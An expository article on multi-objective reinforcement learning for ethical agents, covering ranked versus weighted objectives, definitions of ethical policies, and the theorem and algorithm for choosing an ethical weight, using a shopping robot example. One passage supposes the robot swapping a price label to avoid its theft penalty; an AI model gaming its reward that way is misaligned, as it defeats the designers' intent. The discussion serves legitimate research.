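# Ranking ethical objectives above individual ones in multi-objective reinforcement learning, and what can be proved about the policies learned

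## Rewards, policies and ranked objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to earn as much reward as possible. The designer supplies the reward, a number the agent receives after each action that is high when things go well and low when they go badly. Most systems use a single reward, but many tasks have several objectives, some of them moral. Since 2021, a group of researchers around Manel Rodriguez-Soto has studied agents that receive separate rewards for their own task and for ethical conduct, with the ethical rewards ranked strictly first. The group has proved theorems about which behaviour is optimal under that ranking.

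### Learning from one reward

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For a robot fetching an object from a shop, the state consists of the robot's position, what it is carrying and the length of the queue at the till. Its actions are moving, picking things up, paying and leaving.

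The agent's aim is the total reward over time. Designers usually discount that total, so that later rewards count for less:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 20 ten steps from now counts as about 7.

A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes, or with what probability, in each state. The value of a policy π is the total reward it earns on average, and its value function V gives that average from each possible starting state. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, set out the relation at the heart of most solution methods, the Bellman equation:

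$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

Here T is the transition function and R the reward. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes. The equation depends on the total reward being a plain sum. With finitely many states and actions, there is always an optimal policy that assigns one fixed action to each state.

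An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can still find such a policy. In Q-learning, the best-known method, it keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action. The entry estimates the total that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big)$$

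Suppose the entry is 2, the step brings a reward of −1, and the best entry in the next state is 10. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If the learning rate α is 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way from 2 to 8, which gives 2.6. Once the entries stop changing, the agent takes the action with the highest entry in each state.

### Several rewards and a weighted sum

A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) is the same model with a list of rewards in place of one. Each policy then has a value vector, with one expected total per objective. The shopping robot might have an individual reward for bringing the object home quickly and cheaply, and an ethical reward of −10 whenever it leaves without paying. In this example, the queue is long on one visit in five, and the values per trip are invented and undiscounted. The ethical weight, w, is the factor that multiplies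 the ethical reward before it is added to the individual reward.

| Policy | Individual value | Ethical value | Sum at w = 0.1 | Sum at w = 1 | Sum at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always steal | 10 | −10 | 9 | 0 | −20 |
| Steal only when the queue is long | 8 | −2 | 7.8 | 6 | 2 |
| Always pay | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The two columns don't determine which policy is best, because the more honestly the robot behaves, the less of its task it completes. Some policies can still be ruled out. Under the same assumptions, a policy of stealing only when the queue is *short* would earn 6 and −8, which is worse than the middle row in both columns. The middle row Pareto-dominates that policy, so we can reject it without deciding how much theft matters. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front.

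The usual way to choose among those policies is scalarisation, which combines the values into one number, here the individual value plus w times the ethical value. Always stealing is best when w is below 0.25, occasional stealing when w is between 0.25 and 2, and always paying when w is above 2. All three policies therefore belong to the convex hull, which in this literature means the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. In geometry, the convex hull also includes corner points that are not best for any positive weights. Weighted sums are convenient in practice because, as Roijers and colleagues show, one can apply the weights to each reward as it arrives and get an ordinary MDP that ordinary methods such as Q-learning can solve.

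Weights can also fail to select an action that someone would want. Roijers and colleagues give an example with three actions that earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Someone who wants a little of both objectives may prefer (1, 1), but no weights select it. When the weights add up to 1, it scores 1, while one of the other two actions always scores at least 1.5. The (1, 1) action is on the Pareto front but not on the convex hull. An agent that can toss a coin to choose between the other two actions does better than (1, 1), earning (1.5, 1.5) on average.

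All these values are averages, including the −2 in the table: the robot loses 10 points of ethical reward on one trip in five and none on the others. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) distinguish between evaluating the average result of many runs and evaluating each run before averaging the evaluations. The first method suits a commuter whose employer lets early days make up for late ones, and the second suits a commuter who pays a fine for every late arrival. Rodriguez-Soto's group studies ethical rankings of averages, as in the first method.

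### Why rank at all

Hayes and colleagues describe how engineers usually choose the weights, for example at a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. An engineer puts a large penalty on floods and some reward on electricity, runs the agent, looks at what it does, adjusts the numbers and tries again. Hayes and colleagues call this process "semi-blind" because the engineer sees only the behaviours that the tried weights produce. It also leaves engineers to settle trade-offs that belong to a government or the public. And a single total explains little afterwards. If a robot smashes a vase, a value difference of 3.451 doesn't help explain why, but separate figures for property damage and the risk of hitting the family dog would.

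Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) argued in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* that ethical, legal and safety frameworks for AI all require decisions that take several, possibly conflicting, factors into account. According to Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, they object to weighted sums because the relative scale of the individual rewards will heavily influence what the agent learns. In the table, for example, the robot's best policy at w = 3 is to pay. If a programmer records the individual reward in cents instead of euros and changes nothing else, the sums become 970 for always stealing, 794 for occasional stealing and 400 for paying, so the best policy is to steal on every trip.

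Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add that scale matters most where a duty is meant to be met in full. The table is based on their example, which they credit to Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, of a robot that has to buy an object and should never decide to steal it. No saving makes the theft acceptable, but under a weighted sum a large enough saving always outweighs it.

Lexicographic order needs no exchange rate between ethical and individual values. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines a vector u as ranking above a vector v if u is larger at the first position where they differ. If the ethical value comes first, always paying ranks highest in the table, because its ethical value of 0 is greater than −2 or −10. The individual values are not compared, so changing their unit from euros to cents doesn't affect the result.

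The individual objective matters only when policies tie on the ethical one. Suppose the robot could also pay and then take a detour home, with an individual value of 3 and an ethical value of 0. Always paying has the same ethical value but an individual value of 4, so it is preferred. Shakerinava and colleagues present a small planning problem with the same structure, in which some moves carry a 0.1 probability of an unsafe outcome. From one starting point, the large reward lies on the less safe side, so the optimal policy forgoes it. From another, both directions are equally safe, so the optimal policy moves toward the reward.

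*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that many ethical theories contain claims of lexical priority, under which higher requirements must be satisfied before lower ones count at all. Researchers still build agents on such rankings. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), for example, includes a selection rule that first minimises the expected number of norm violations and puts task reward last. As Shakerinava and colleagues note, even the smallest gain on the top objective outranks any gain lower down. A policy that earned 1,000 on the task and stole once in ten thousand trips would have an ethical value of −0.001, so it would rank below a policy that always paid.

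### Constraints, and the limits of a single number

A constraint is easily confused with a ranking. It sets a minimum for one objective and maximises another among the policies that meet it. If the ethical value in the table must be at least −3, the best permitted policy is to steal when the queue is long. If it must be at least −1, always paying is the only row that qualifies, but a robot can also meet the requirement by flipping a coin before each trip to choose between the last two rows. It then averages 6 on the individual objective and −1 on the ethical one, and steals on one trip in ten. Once the minimum is met, a constraint gives no weight to further ethical improvement, whereas a lexicographic order always puts it first.

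A minimum can also be too high. If the till sometimes broke down, so that no policy could do better than −0.5, a requirement of 0 would rule out every policy, while the lexicographic order would still select the best one available. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, count it as an advantage that the designer need not know beforehand what level of safety the environment allows. The two approaches agree when the minimum equals the highest attainable ethical value, which a designer rarely knows at the start.

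Lexicographic order violates continuity, the assumption in classical utility theory that if p is better than q and q is better than r, then some lottery between p and r is exactly as good as q. Let p be always paying, q the honest detour and r always stealing. A lottery with any chance of r has an ethical value below 0 and so ranks below q. The only other lottery is p itself, which ranks above q, so none is exactly as good as q. Shakerinava and colleagues recall the general result that when the possible value pairs fill a whole square, no assignment of a single number to each pair can reproduce their lexicographic order.

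A single ordinary reward can still select the same best policy as the ranking, as every w above 2 does in the table, but it may order the other policies differently. At w = 3, a robot that steals on one trip in fifty and pays on the others scores 3.52, ahead of the honest detour at 3, whereas the ranking puts the detour ahead. The 2021 theorem of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concerns only optimal policies: in a finite environment where ethical behaviour is possible, some weight makes every optimal policy ethical in their sense. The scale objection therefore applies much less to weights computed from the environment than to guessed ones.

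### Four claims under one word

"Guarantee" turns up throughout this literature, and it can cover four different claims, each of which later sections test.

One is that the rewards express the intended ethics. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues split the design of an ethical environment into reward specification, which turns ethical knowledge into numbers, and ethical embedding, which combines those numbers with the individual reward. Their proofs concern the embedding and take the specification as given. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that behaviour learned from a misspecified reward may deviate significantly from what people wanted, and cite studies in which current ways of writing rewards often lead to errors. For example, the shopping robot loses 10 points for leaving without paying, but if it swaps the price label for a lower one and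 pays that price, it loses no points and gets the highest possible ethical value, 0.

Another claim is that the optimal policies are ethical, given the rewards as written. The 2021 theorem provides this optimality guarantee. The guarantee is about the environment and holds whether or not any agent learns anything there.

A learning guarantee is a proof that a particular algorithm converges to an optimal policy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write that an agent will always learn ethical policies in the environments they design, but their theorem covers only which policies are optimal. Whether an agent learns one of them depends on its learning algorithm. Skalse and colleagues prove convergence for algorithms that keep the ranked rewards separate, under conditions that include finitely many states and actions. It is less clear what guarantees earlier methods of that kind had. Tercan and Prabhu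 (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the few existing approaches as heuristics without theoretical guarantees, because the Bellman equation does not apply to them.

A shopkeeper would care whether the trained robot behaves ethically in use, but convergence describes only the limit of endless training. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms guarantee a safe policy in that limit, but not safety during training. Their proof also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. A robot learning in a real shop would therefore have to walk out without paying many times before the estimates for theft in its table were accurate.

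## How an ethical policy is defined

The optimality guarantee covers only ethical policies, so its worth depends on how "ethical" is defined. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) gives a detailed definition. A moral value such as honesty or civility is translated into penalties and rewards, and a policy is ethical if its total penalties and rewards meet the required levels.

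### Duty and praise

The definition of an ethical policy is based on a distinction from moral philosophy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, following the philosopher David Heyd, write that older ethical theories sorted actions into three kinds: good actions, which people had a duty to do; bad actions, which they had a duty to avoid; and all other actions, which they were free to do. Twentieth-century philosophers such as Urmson and Chisholm discussed a fourth kind, called supererogatory actions, which are good to do but not a duty, such as acts of charity.

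If such actions exist, knowing that an action is good doesn't settle whether it is a duty. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore judge every action on two dimensions. The deontic dimension is whether morality obliges, permits or prohibits the action, and the axiological dimension is how praiseworthy or blameworthy it is. They report Heyd's view that the deontic dimension sets the minimum conditions of morality, while the axiological dimension contains ideals that one can recommend but not strictly require.

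### From a moral value to rewards

A moral value v is a pair ⟨N, E⟩. N is a finite set of norms, each of which prohibits, permits or obliges one action. E is a function that scores actions from −1 (strongly goes against the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it). To keep the norms and scores consistent, a prohibited action must score below 0 and an obligatory one must score at least 0.

Each norm then becomes a penalty function. For a norm n about an action k, the penalty for taking action a in state s is:

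$$P_n(s,a)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } n \text{ prohibits } k \text{ and } a=k\\ -1 & \text{if } n \text{ obliges } k,\ k \text{ is available in } s \text{ and } a\neq k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A permission never produces a penalty. The normative reward is the sum of the penalties, the evaluative reward is the positive part of the score, and the ethical reward adds the two:

$$R_N(s,a)=\sum_{n\in N}P_n(s,a),\qquad R_E(s,a)=\max(0,E(a)),\qquad R_v=R_N+R_E$$

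The shopping robot is the example again, with honesty as the moral value. The scores below are invented, and the robot now loses 1 point for a breach instead of the 10 used earlier.

| Action | Norm | Score E | Normative reward | Evaluative reward | Ethical reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave without paying | Prohibited | −0.9 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Swap the price label | Prohibited | −0.4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
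| Take a second free sample | None | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk down the aisle | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand in a lost wallet | None | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Leaving without paying is more blameworthy than swapping a label, but both carry a penalty of 1 point. Taking the second free sample is slightly blameworthy but carries no penalty. To avoid restricting the agent's choices further, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues deliberately give 0 to actions that are blameworthy but permitted. Negative scores therefore don't enter the reward and are used only to check consistency with the norms.

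Obligations need more care than prohibitions, because an agent can breach an obligation only in a state where the obligatory action is available. Suppose the designer obliges the robot to pay, and paying is possible only at the till. The robot loses 1 point for each step it spends at the till without paying, but it loses nothing if it avoids the till and leaves through the back door. The designer therefore has to add a prohibition on leaving with unpaid goods, as in the table.

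The definitions of good behaviour use a policy's value on each reward. A policy π\* is ethical if it incurs no normative penalties and earns as much evaluative reward as any policy can:

$$V_N^{\pi^*}=0,\qquad V_E^{\pi^*}=\max_{\pi}V_E^{\pi}$$

It is ethical-optimal if it also earns the most individual reward of any policy in the set of ethical policies, Πe:

$$V_0^{\pi^*}=\max_{\pi\in\Pi_e}V_0^{\pi}$$

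Suppose a lost wallet is on the shop floor. If the robot pays and ignores the wallet, its individual value is 4 and its evaluative value is 0. If it hands in the wallet and then pays, the delay lowers its individual value to 3, but its evaluative value rises to 0.8, the highest available. Of these two policies, only the second is ethical. A policy of handing in the wallet, paying and then dawdling on the way home is also ethical, but it is not ethical-optimal because its individual value is only 2.

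### No breaches, or as few as possible

The group has changed how it defines the normative half. *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) requires zero penalties from every state. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021) instead requires a policy that is optimal on both normative and evaluative value. The 2022 definition again requires zero penalties.

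If some policy never breaks a norm, the two wordings agree, because a sum of penalties can never exceed 0. They differ when every policy sometimes breaks a norm, as in the shop with the faulty till. Under the 2021 formula, the most careful robot in that shop can still count as ethical if it also earns the most praise available, whereas under the 2022 formula no policy there is ethical.

The explanation that accompanies the 2021 formula describes an ethical policy as one that abides by all the norms, so the weaker standard may not have been intended. Under that formula, however, "ethical" can mean the least bad policy available, and a shopkeeper could not learn from a certificate of ethical behaviour that the robot sometimes steals. The 2022 formula keeps the ordinary meaning of the word but gives the designer no guidance for the shop with the faulty till.

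A philosophical argument favours the stricter wording. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that rewards come in degrees, whereas an action is either wrong or not. They conclude that a reward cannot itself express rightness or wrongness, although one can call a policy right or wrong by comparing it with a standard. A threshold of zero penalties is such a standard, because a policy either meets it or doesn't.

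### Stricter than putting norms first

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require an ethical policy to break no norms and to be as praiseworthy as any other policy, including those that break norms, because the maximum in the evaluative condition is taken over all policies. This is stronger than ranking norms above praise, which would only require an agent to do as much good as it can without breaking norms.

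*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an agent deciding whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. If a norm prohibits stealing, the consistency rule requires a negative score for the theft itself, but giving the insulin to the patient is a separate action and can score 1. The agent's only alternative is to phone for a doctor, who may come too late. Stealing has a normative value of −1 and an evaluative value of 1, while phoning has a normative value of 0 and an evaluative value of 0.3.

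Ranking norms first selects phoning. Under the 2022 definition neither policy is ethical, because stealing breaks a norm and phoning falls short of the highest evaluative value. Adding the two values also favours phoning, which totals 0.3 against 0 for stealing. But if the stolen insulin would serve two patients, stealing totals −1 + 2 = 1, which is higher than the total for phoning.

In 2021, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues kept the normative and evaluative rewards separate because an agent might otherwise accumulate praiseworthy actions while disregarding some of its duties. Yet their theorem of that year gives both rewards the same weight, and the 2022 construction adds them together from the start, on the ground that the ethics literature treats them as equally important. That conclusion is surprising if Heyd is right that norms are the minimum and praise concerns higher ideals.

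The assumption that at least one ethical policy exists prevents the exchange. Call the highest attainable evaluative value M. An ethical policy has a normative value of 0 and an evaluative value of M, so its ethical value is M. No policy can have a normative value above 0 or an evaluative value above M, so any other policy whose ethical value is M must also reach both limits and is therefore ethical. This proves specification soundness, the 2022 paper's term for the property that, if an ethical policy exists, every policy that maximises the ethical reward is ethical.

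When one policy is best for both norms and praise, ranking norms above praise, ranking praise above norms and adding the two with any positive weights all select the same policies. The definition therefore gives norms no priority over praise. It applies only where the two never compete. In the insulin case they do compete, so no policy meets the definition.

### Praiseworthy acts become compulsory

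The evaluative condition causes a different problem even where norms and praise don't compete. In 2020, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues described recommended actions as good to do but not bad to leave undone, which is what makes an act supererogatory. Under their definition, however, an agent that leaves one undone is no longer ethical.

In the Public Civility Game, a small test environment from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, an agent finds rubbish blocking its path. The agent may throw the rubbish aside as long as the rubbish hits nobody, but the researchers also state that the only ethical behaviour is to carry it to the bin. Throwing it aside harmlessly is therefore permitted but not ethical. In 2021 they chose, for simplicity, to call every policy outside their definition "unethical". That includes the policy of this agent and that of the robot that pays for its shopping but ignores the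 lost wallet, as well as that of the robot that steals.

Lowering an action's score doesn't make it optional. If handing in the wallet scored 0.01, the highest evaluative value would still include that 0.01, and the robot would have to hand in the wallet to reach that value, however much this interfered with its task. The size of a score matters only when praiseworthy acts compete with each other. The designer can make an act optional by scoring it 0, but then the robot has no ethical incentive to do it.

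This definition can be very demanding. If a shop always has another customer who needs help carrying bags, and each act of help scores 0.5, then a robot that stops helping to go home gives up evaluative reward. An ethical robot would therefore never take the shopping home.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their definition may seem too restrictive. They ask readers to treat it as a requirement for the theoretical guarantees, and compare it to game theory's assumption that rational agents always maximise their utility. The comparison is a reasonable defence of a modelling choice, but it doesn't show that the policies left out are unethical. Game theory's assumption likewise doesn't show that a person who settles for a good-enough flat is irrational.

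The guarantees also probably don't need such a strict definition. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) borrows the terms "ethical" and "ethical-optimal" but defines an ethical policy as one that is optimal for the penalties alone. In a finite environment, a designer can still raise the weight on those penalties until no policy with avoidable breaches is optimal, and this argument doesn't involve praise. The strict definition becomes necessary when the designer combines norms and praise into one ethical reward with one weight, because without it enough praise could outweigh a breach.

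One alternative is to put norms first and weigh praiseworthy acts against the task. Suppose that, among policies that break no norm, the robot maximises its individual value plus twice its evaluative value. Handing in the wallet is then worth 1.6 points of individual reward. The robot does it when the delay loses 1 point, but not when the owner lives across town and returning the wallet loses 3. This brings back an exchange rate, though only between the task and acts that nobody has a duty to perform. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests instead selecting policies that meet a minimum threshold on each virtue, which would require a robot to do some good but not all the good it could.

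The objection also applies to machines. Part of the case for supererogation is that people have lives of their own, which morality shouldn't consume entirely. A shopping robot has no such life, but its owner does, and has to wait for the shopping. The simplest fix is to change the terms. In 2020 the group had separate names for a norm-compliant policy, which incurs no penalties, and a praiseworthy policy, which earns the most evaluative reward. It reserved "ethically-aligned" for policies that are both. The robot that ignores the wallet can then be accurately described as norm-compliant.

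### Conflicting duties

The definition of a moral value also leaves out moral dilemmas. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that the norms of a value never contradict each other, since contradictory norms would amount to a dilemma with no solution. They justify this assumption by paraphrasing the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a true dilemma has good arguments for every option, so an artificial agent cannot do more harm than a human would, even if it decides wrongly. The "sequential moral dilemmas" in the title of their 2020 paper are instead situations in which agents that pursue their own interests settle into behaviour that is not ethically aligned.

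Russell's reasoning is plausible for dilemmas in which the arguments are evenly balanced, but in many conflicts between duties they aren't. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an example from the philosopher Peter Singer, in which you can either keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner or save a drowning child. Almost nobody finds this choice hard. But if one norm obliges you to go to the dinner and another obliges you to rescue the child, each choice incurs a penalty of 1 point, so the normative reward is the same for both.

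A designer can avoid the conflict by writing a narrower norm, such as a duty to keep promises unless a life is in danger. In the 2020 version every norm had an explicit condition for when it applied, but in the 2022 version that information has to go into the states and actions. In the Public Civility Game, for instance, the prohibited action is throwing rubbish so that it hits the other agent, rather than throwing rubbish in general. This works for conflicts that the designer foresees, but the designer has to make the moral judgement about which duty gives way before formalising the problem.

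Other researchers build conflict resolution into the agent. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a delivery robot that must cross a narrow bridge. It has a duty not to push people off the bridge and a duty to rescue anyone who has fallen in the water. The robot stores these duties as rules that lead from facts to obligations, and when it can't meet both, it follows a priority order. It learns the rules and the order from the feedback of a "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the system.

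A priority order can resolve conflicts that equal penalties leave tied, but someone still has to supply the right order. Dargasz considers a robot that learns to put rescue first and therefore pushes one person off a bridge to save another from drowning. She calls this reasoning arguably sound, but many people would disagree, and the architecture provides no way to determine who is right.

### When breaches add up

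Every breach carries a penalty of 1 point, so swapping two price labels counts as worse than leaving once without paying for a television. The 2020 version was more flexible because each norm had its own penalty. A designer could set a penalty of 2 points for leaving without paying and 1 for swapping a label. Two label swaps would then count the same as one theft, and three would count as worse.

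A higher penalty for theft makes it harder for label swaps to outweigh a theft, but they can still outweigh a small risk of one. If the robot has at most 100 chances to swap a label, a penalty of 101 for theft ensures that no number of swaps outweighs a certain theft. But a one-in-a-hundred chance of theft would carry an average penalty of only 1.01, about the same as one certain swap. Discounting also distorts the comparison. With a discount factor of 0.7, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use in an experiment, a one-point penalty for a breach ten steps from now counts for less than 0.03 points, so postponing the breach scores almost as well as avoiding it.

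None of this affects a policy that is ethical in the 2022 sense, because the penalties total 0 only if the policy never incurs one, whatever their sizes. For any other policy, the sum determines which failings count as worse. Such a policy may belong to an agent that is still learning, one whose training stopped too early, or one in an environment where some breach is unavoidable.

Adding is reasonable for breaches of the same kind, since stealing twice is worse than stealing once. Breaches of different kinds are harder to compare. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that moral reasons, such as promises and harms, differ in kind, and that we should expect them to be more than numbers that can always be added. They also note that a reason can still matter after a weightier one overrides it. If you break a promise to a friend to save a child, you act rightly, but the promise still explains why you feel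 you owe your friend an apology. The 2022 construction cannot represent such a reason. If the promise is a norm, breaking it disqualifies the policy, and if it is only a negative score, it is left out of the reward.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want their definition to be compatible with virtue ethics, consequentialism and duty ethics, which they regard as complementary. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* instead offers separate frameworks for different theories, including one for prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. Dargasz doubts that rewards can be neutral between ethical theories. She thinks teaching ethics through rewards fits most naturally with consequentialism, because it judges actions purely by their consequences.

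Her description is only partly true of the 2022 construction. The penalties attach to the agent's own actions, so an agent gains nothing by stealing to prevent two thefts by someone else, and the zero-penalty condition is as strict as any duty. But the agent does weigh its own breaches against each other over time. If committing one breach now is the only way to avoid two later, the agent scores −1 instead of −2 by committing it. Duty ethics, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe it, instead judges an action by whether it agrees with a duty, regardless of the consequences.

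## Turning the ranking into a single reward

A designer who has written the ethical rewards still has to make the agent put them first. One option is a special learning algorithm that handles ranked rewards. Rodriguez-Soto's group instead combines the individual and ethical rewards into one number that any ordinary algorithm can maximise. *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, 2025) gives a practical reason for this choice. If the priority of ethics depends on the learning algorithm, whoever owns the agent controls that priority, because they pick the algorithm. A reward built into the environment applies to everyone who trains an agent there.

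### The embedding problem

The ethical embedding problem is to find positive weights such that every optimal policy for the weighted sum is also ethical-optimal. The combined reward is

$$R = R_0 + w_N R_N + w_E R_E$$

The individual reward can keep a weight of 1, because multiplying all three weights by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are best. The weights must make every optimal policy ethical-optimal, because if an unethical policy tied with an ethical-optimal one, an agent could learn either and still be optimal.

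*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* contains the existence theorem: some weights solve the problem if the environment is finite and at least one ethical policy exists. A later section examines these conditions. Under the theorem, the two ethical weights can be equal, which leaves one unknown, the ethical weight w, and two objectives, the individual value V₀ and the ethical value Vₑ = V_N + V_E. Dargasz restates the problem in this two-objective form, in which the theorem is also easiest to prove.

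### Why a large enough weight exists

From a fixed starting state, all ethical-optimal policies have the same pair of values, (V₀\*, Vₑ\*). Vₑ\* is the highest ethical value any policy attains, and V₀\* is the highest individual value among the policies that attain Vₑ\*. Because an ethical policy exists, the specification soundness result in the previous section implies that the ethical policies are exactly those with an ethical value of Vₑ\*.

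Now take any unethical policy ρ that assigns one fixed action to each state. Its ethical shortfall is D(ρ) = Vₑ\* − Vₑ^ρ, which is always positive. Its individual advantage is A(ρ) = V₀^ρ − V₀\*, which may be positive or negative. The policy scores below the ethical-optimal ones when

$$V_0^{\rho}+w\,V_e^{\rho}\;<\;V_0^{*}+w\,V_e^{*}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w>\frac{A(\rho)}{D(\rho)}$$

So each unethical policy has its own ratio, and any weight above that ratio defeats it. Raising the weight further never brings the policy back. A finite environment has finitely many policies of this kind, so one of the ratios is the largest:

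$$\bar w=\max\Big(0,\ \max_{\rho\ \text{unethical}}\frac{A(\rho)}{D(\rho)}\Big)$$

At any weight above this threshold, every unethical policy scores lower than the ethical-optimal ones. Ethical policies that neglect the task, such as paying and then dawdling on the way home, have the same ethical value as the ethical-optimal ones but a lower individual value, so they score lower at every weight. Only ethical-optimal policies are therefore optimal for the single reward. If the agent can start in several states, the designer repeats the calculation for each and takes the largest threshold.

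The shopping robot from the first section illustrates the formula. It chooses whether to steal when the queue is short and whether to steal when it is long, so it has four deterministic policies. The ethical-optimal policy is to always pay, which has values of 4 and 0. The other three compare with it as follows.

| Policy | Individual advantage | Ethical shortfall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always steal | 6 | 10 | 0.6 |
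| Steal only when the queue is long | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Steal only when the queue is short | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |

The threshold is 2, as in the first section, and is set by the policy that steals least often. Each theft during a long queue saves the robot 20 points of individual value and incurs a 10-point penalty. The weight must be large enough for the weighted penalty to exceed the gain from the most profitable theft, however rare that theft is. If the queue were long on only one trip in a thousand, the policy's advantage in individual value and its shortfall in ethical value would shrink by the same factor, and their ratio would still be 2.

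The argument so far covers only deterministic policies, but a policy can also choose its actions at random. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes the result that any policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of those of deterministic policies. The occupancy measure records how often, with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. Values are sums of rewards multiplied by these frequencies, so a randomized policy's value pair is the same weighted average of deterministic value pairs, and so is its score. This average can equal the highest score only if every deterministic policy in it has the highest score. Above the threshold, only ethical-optimal policies do, so an optimal randomized policy has their values too.

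The group has published the argument in different forms. *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar), a companion to the 2021 paper, starts from an arbitrary weight and raises it until no unethical policy is optimal. The 2022 paper by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues gives the individual objective a weight of 1 − w and the ethical one a weight of w. At w = 0 an unethical policy with a higher individual return scores higher, and at w = 1 the ethical-optimal policy does, so the two must tie somewhere in between. They tie where w/(1 − w) equals the ratio A/D, so a ratio of 2, for example, corresponds to w = 2/3.

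The theorem implies that the ethical-optimal value pair lies on the convex hull. A strict ranking prefers a pair with the highest ethical value, and with finitely many deterministic policies, that pair is a corner of the hull. The (1, 1) action in the first section was a compromise between two objectives and did not lie on the hull.

### Computing the weight

Any weight above the threshold works, but choosing a large weight, such as a million, doesn't remove the need to calculate the threshold. A million is enough only if no unethical policy has a ratio above a million, and a ratio can be very large when the shortfall is tiny. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also have a reason to prefer small weights, since they want the new environment to stay as close as possible to the original one, in which the agent was rewarded only for its task.

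Listing all the policies and computing their ratios is impractical except in very small problems. An environment with 100 states and 6 actions has 6¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, which is more than 10⁷⁷. The 2021 algorithm uses the convex hull to avoid listing them all, and it has three steps.

It first computes the relevant part of the hull, which is the set of policies that are optimal for some positive ethical weight shared by norms and praise. To do this, it adapts Barrett and Narayanan's Convex Hull Value Iteration. Ordinary value iteration applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until it has the best attainable value of each state. The convex hull version stores a set of value vectors for each state instead of one number. In each round, it adds the immediate rewards to the discounted vectors of the next states, pools the results for all actions, and discards any vector that isn't optimal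 for any weight.

The algorithm then picks the vector with the highest ethical value on the partial hull. This vector must belong to the ethical-optimal policies because, by the theorem, they are optimal for some weight of the required form, so their vector is on the partial hull.

Finally, the algorithm solves for the weight. For each starting state and each other policy on the partial hull, it requires

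$$V_0^{*}+w\,V_e^{*}>V_0^{\pi}+w\,V_e^{\pi}$$

Every term except the weight w is already known, so each inequality gives one ratio, and w must exceed the largest of these ratios. Only the policies on the hull need to be checked, because for any weight, one of them has the highest score in the environment. A policy that outscores all the others on the hull therefore outscores every other policy in the environment.

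The output is an ordinary MDP with the reward R₀ + w(R_N + R_E). The agent can still take unethical actions, such as stealing or throwing rubbish at people, but a policy that does so is no longer optimal.

Most of the computing time goes into finding the hull. According to the 2021 paper, this takes on the order of n log n times as long as ordinary value iteration, where n is the number of policies on the hull. Ordinary value iteration is itself slow when there are many states. Mayoral-Macau reports that the group had to shrink one multi-agent game to a 3 × 4 grid with two agents. *Safety embedding* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) also cites the heavy computation required by earlier embedding methods as a reason to look for another.

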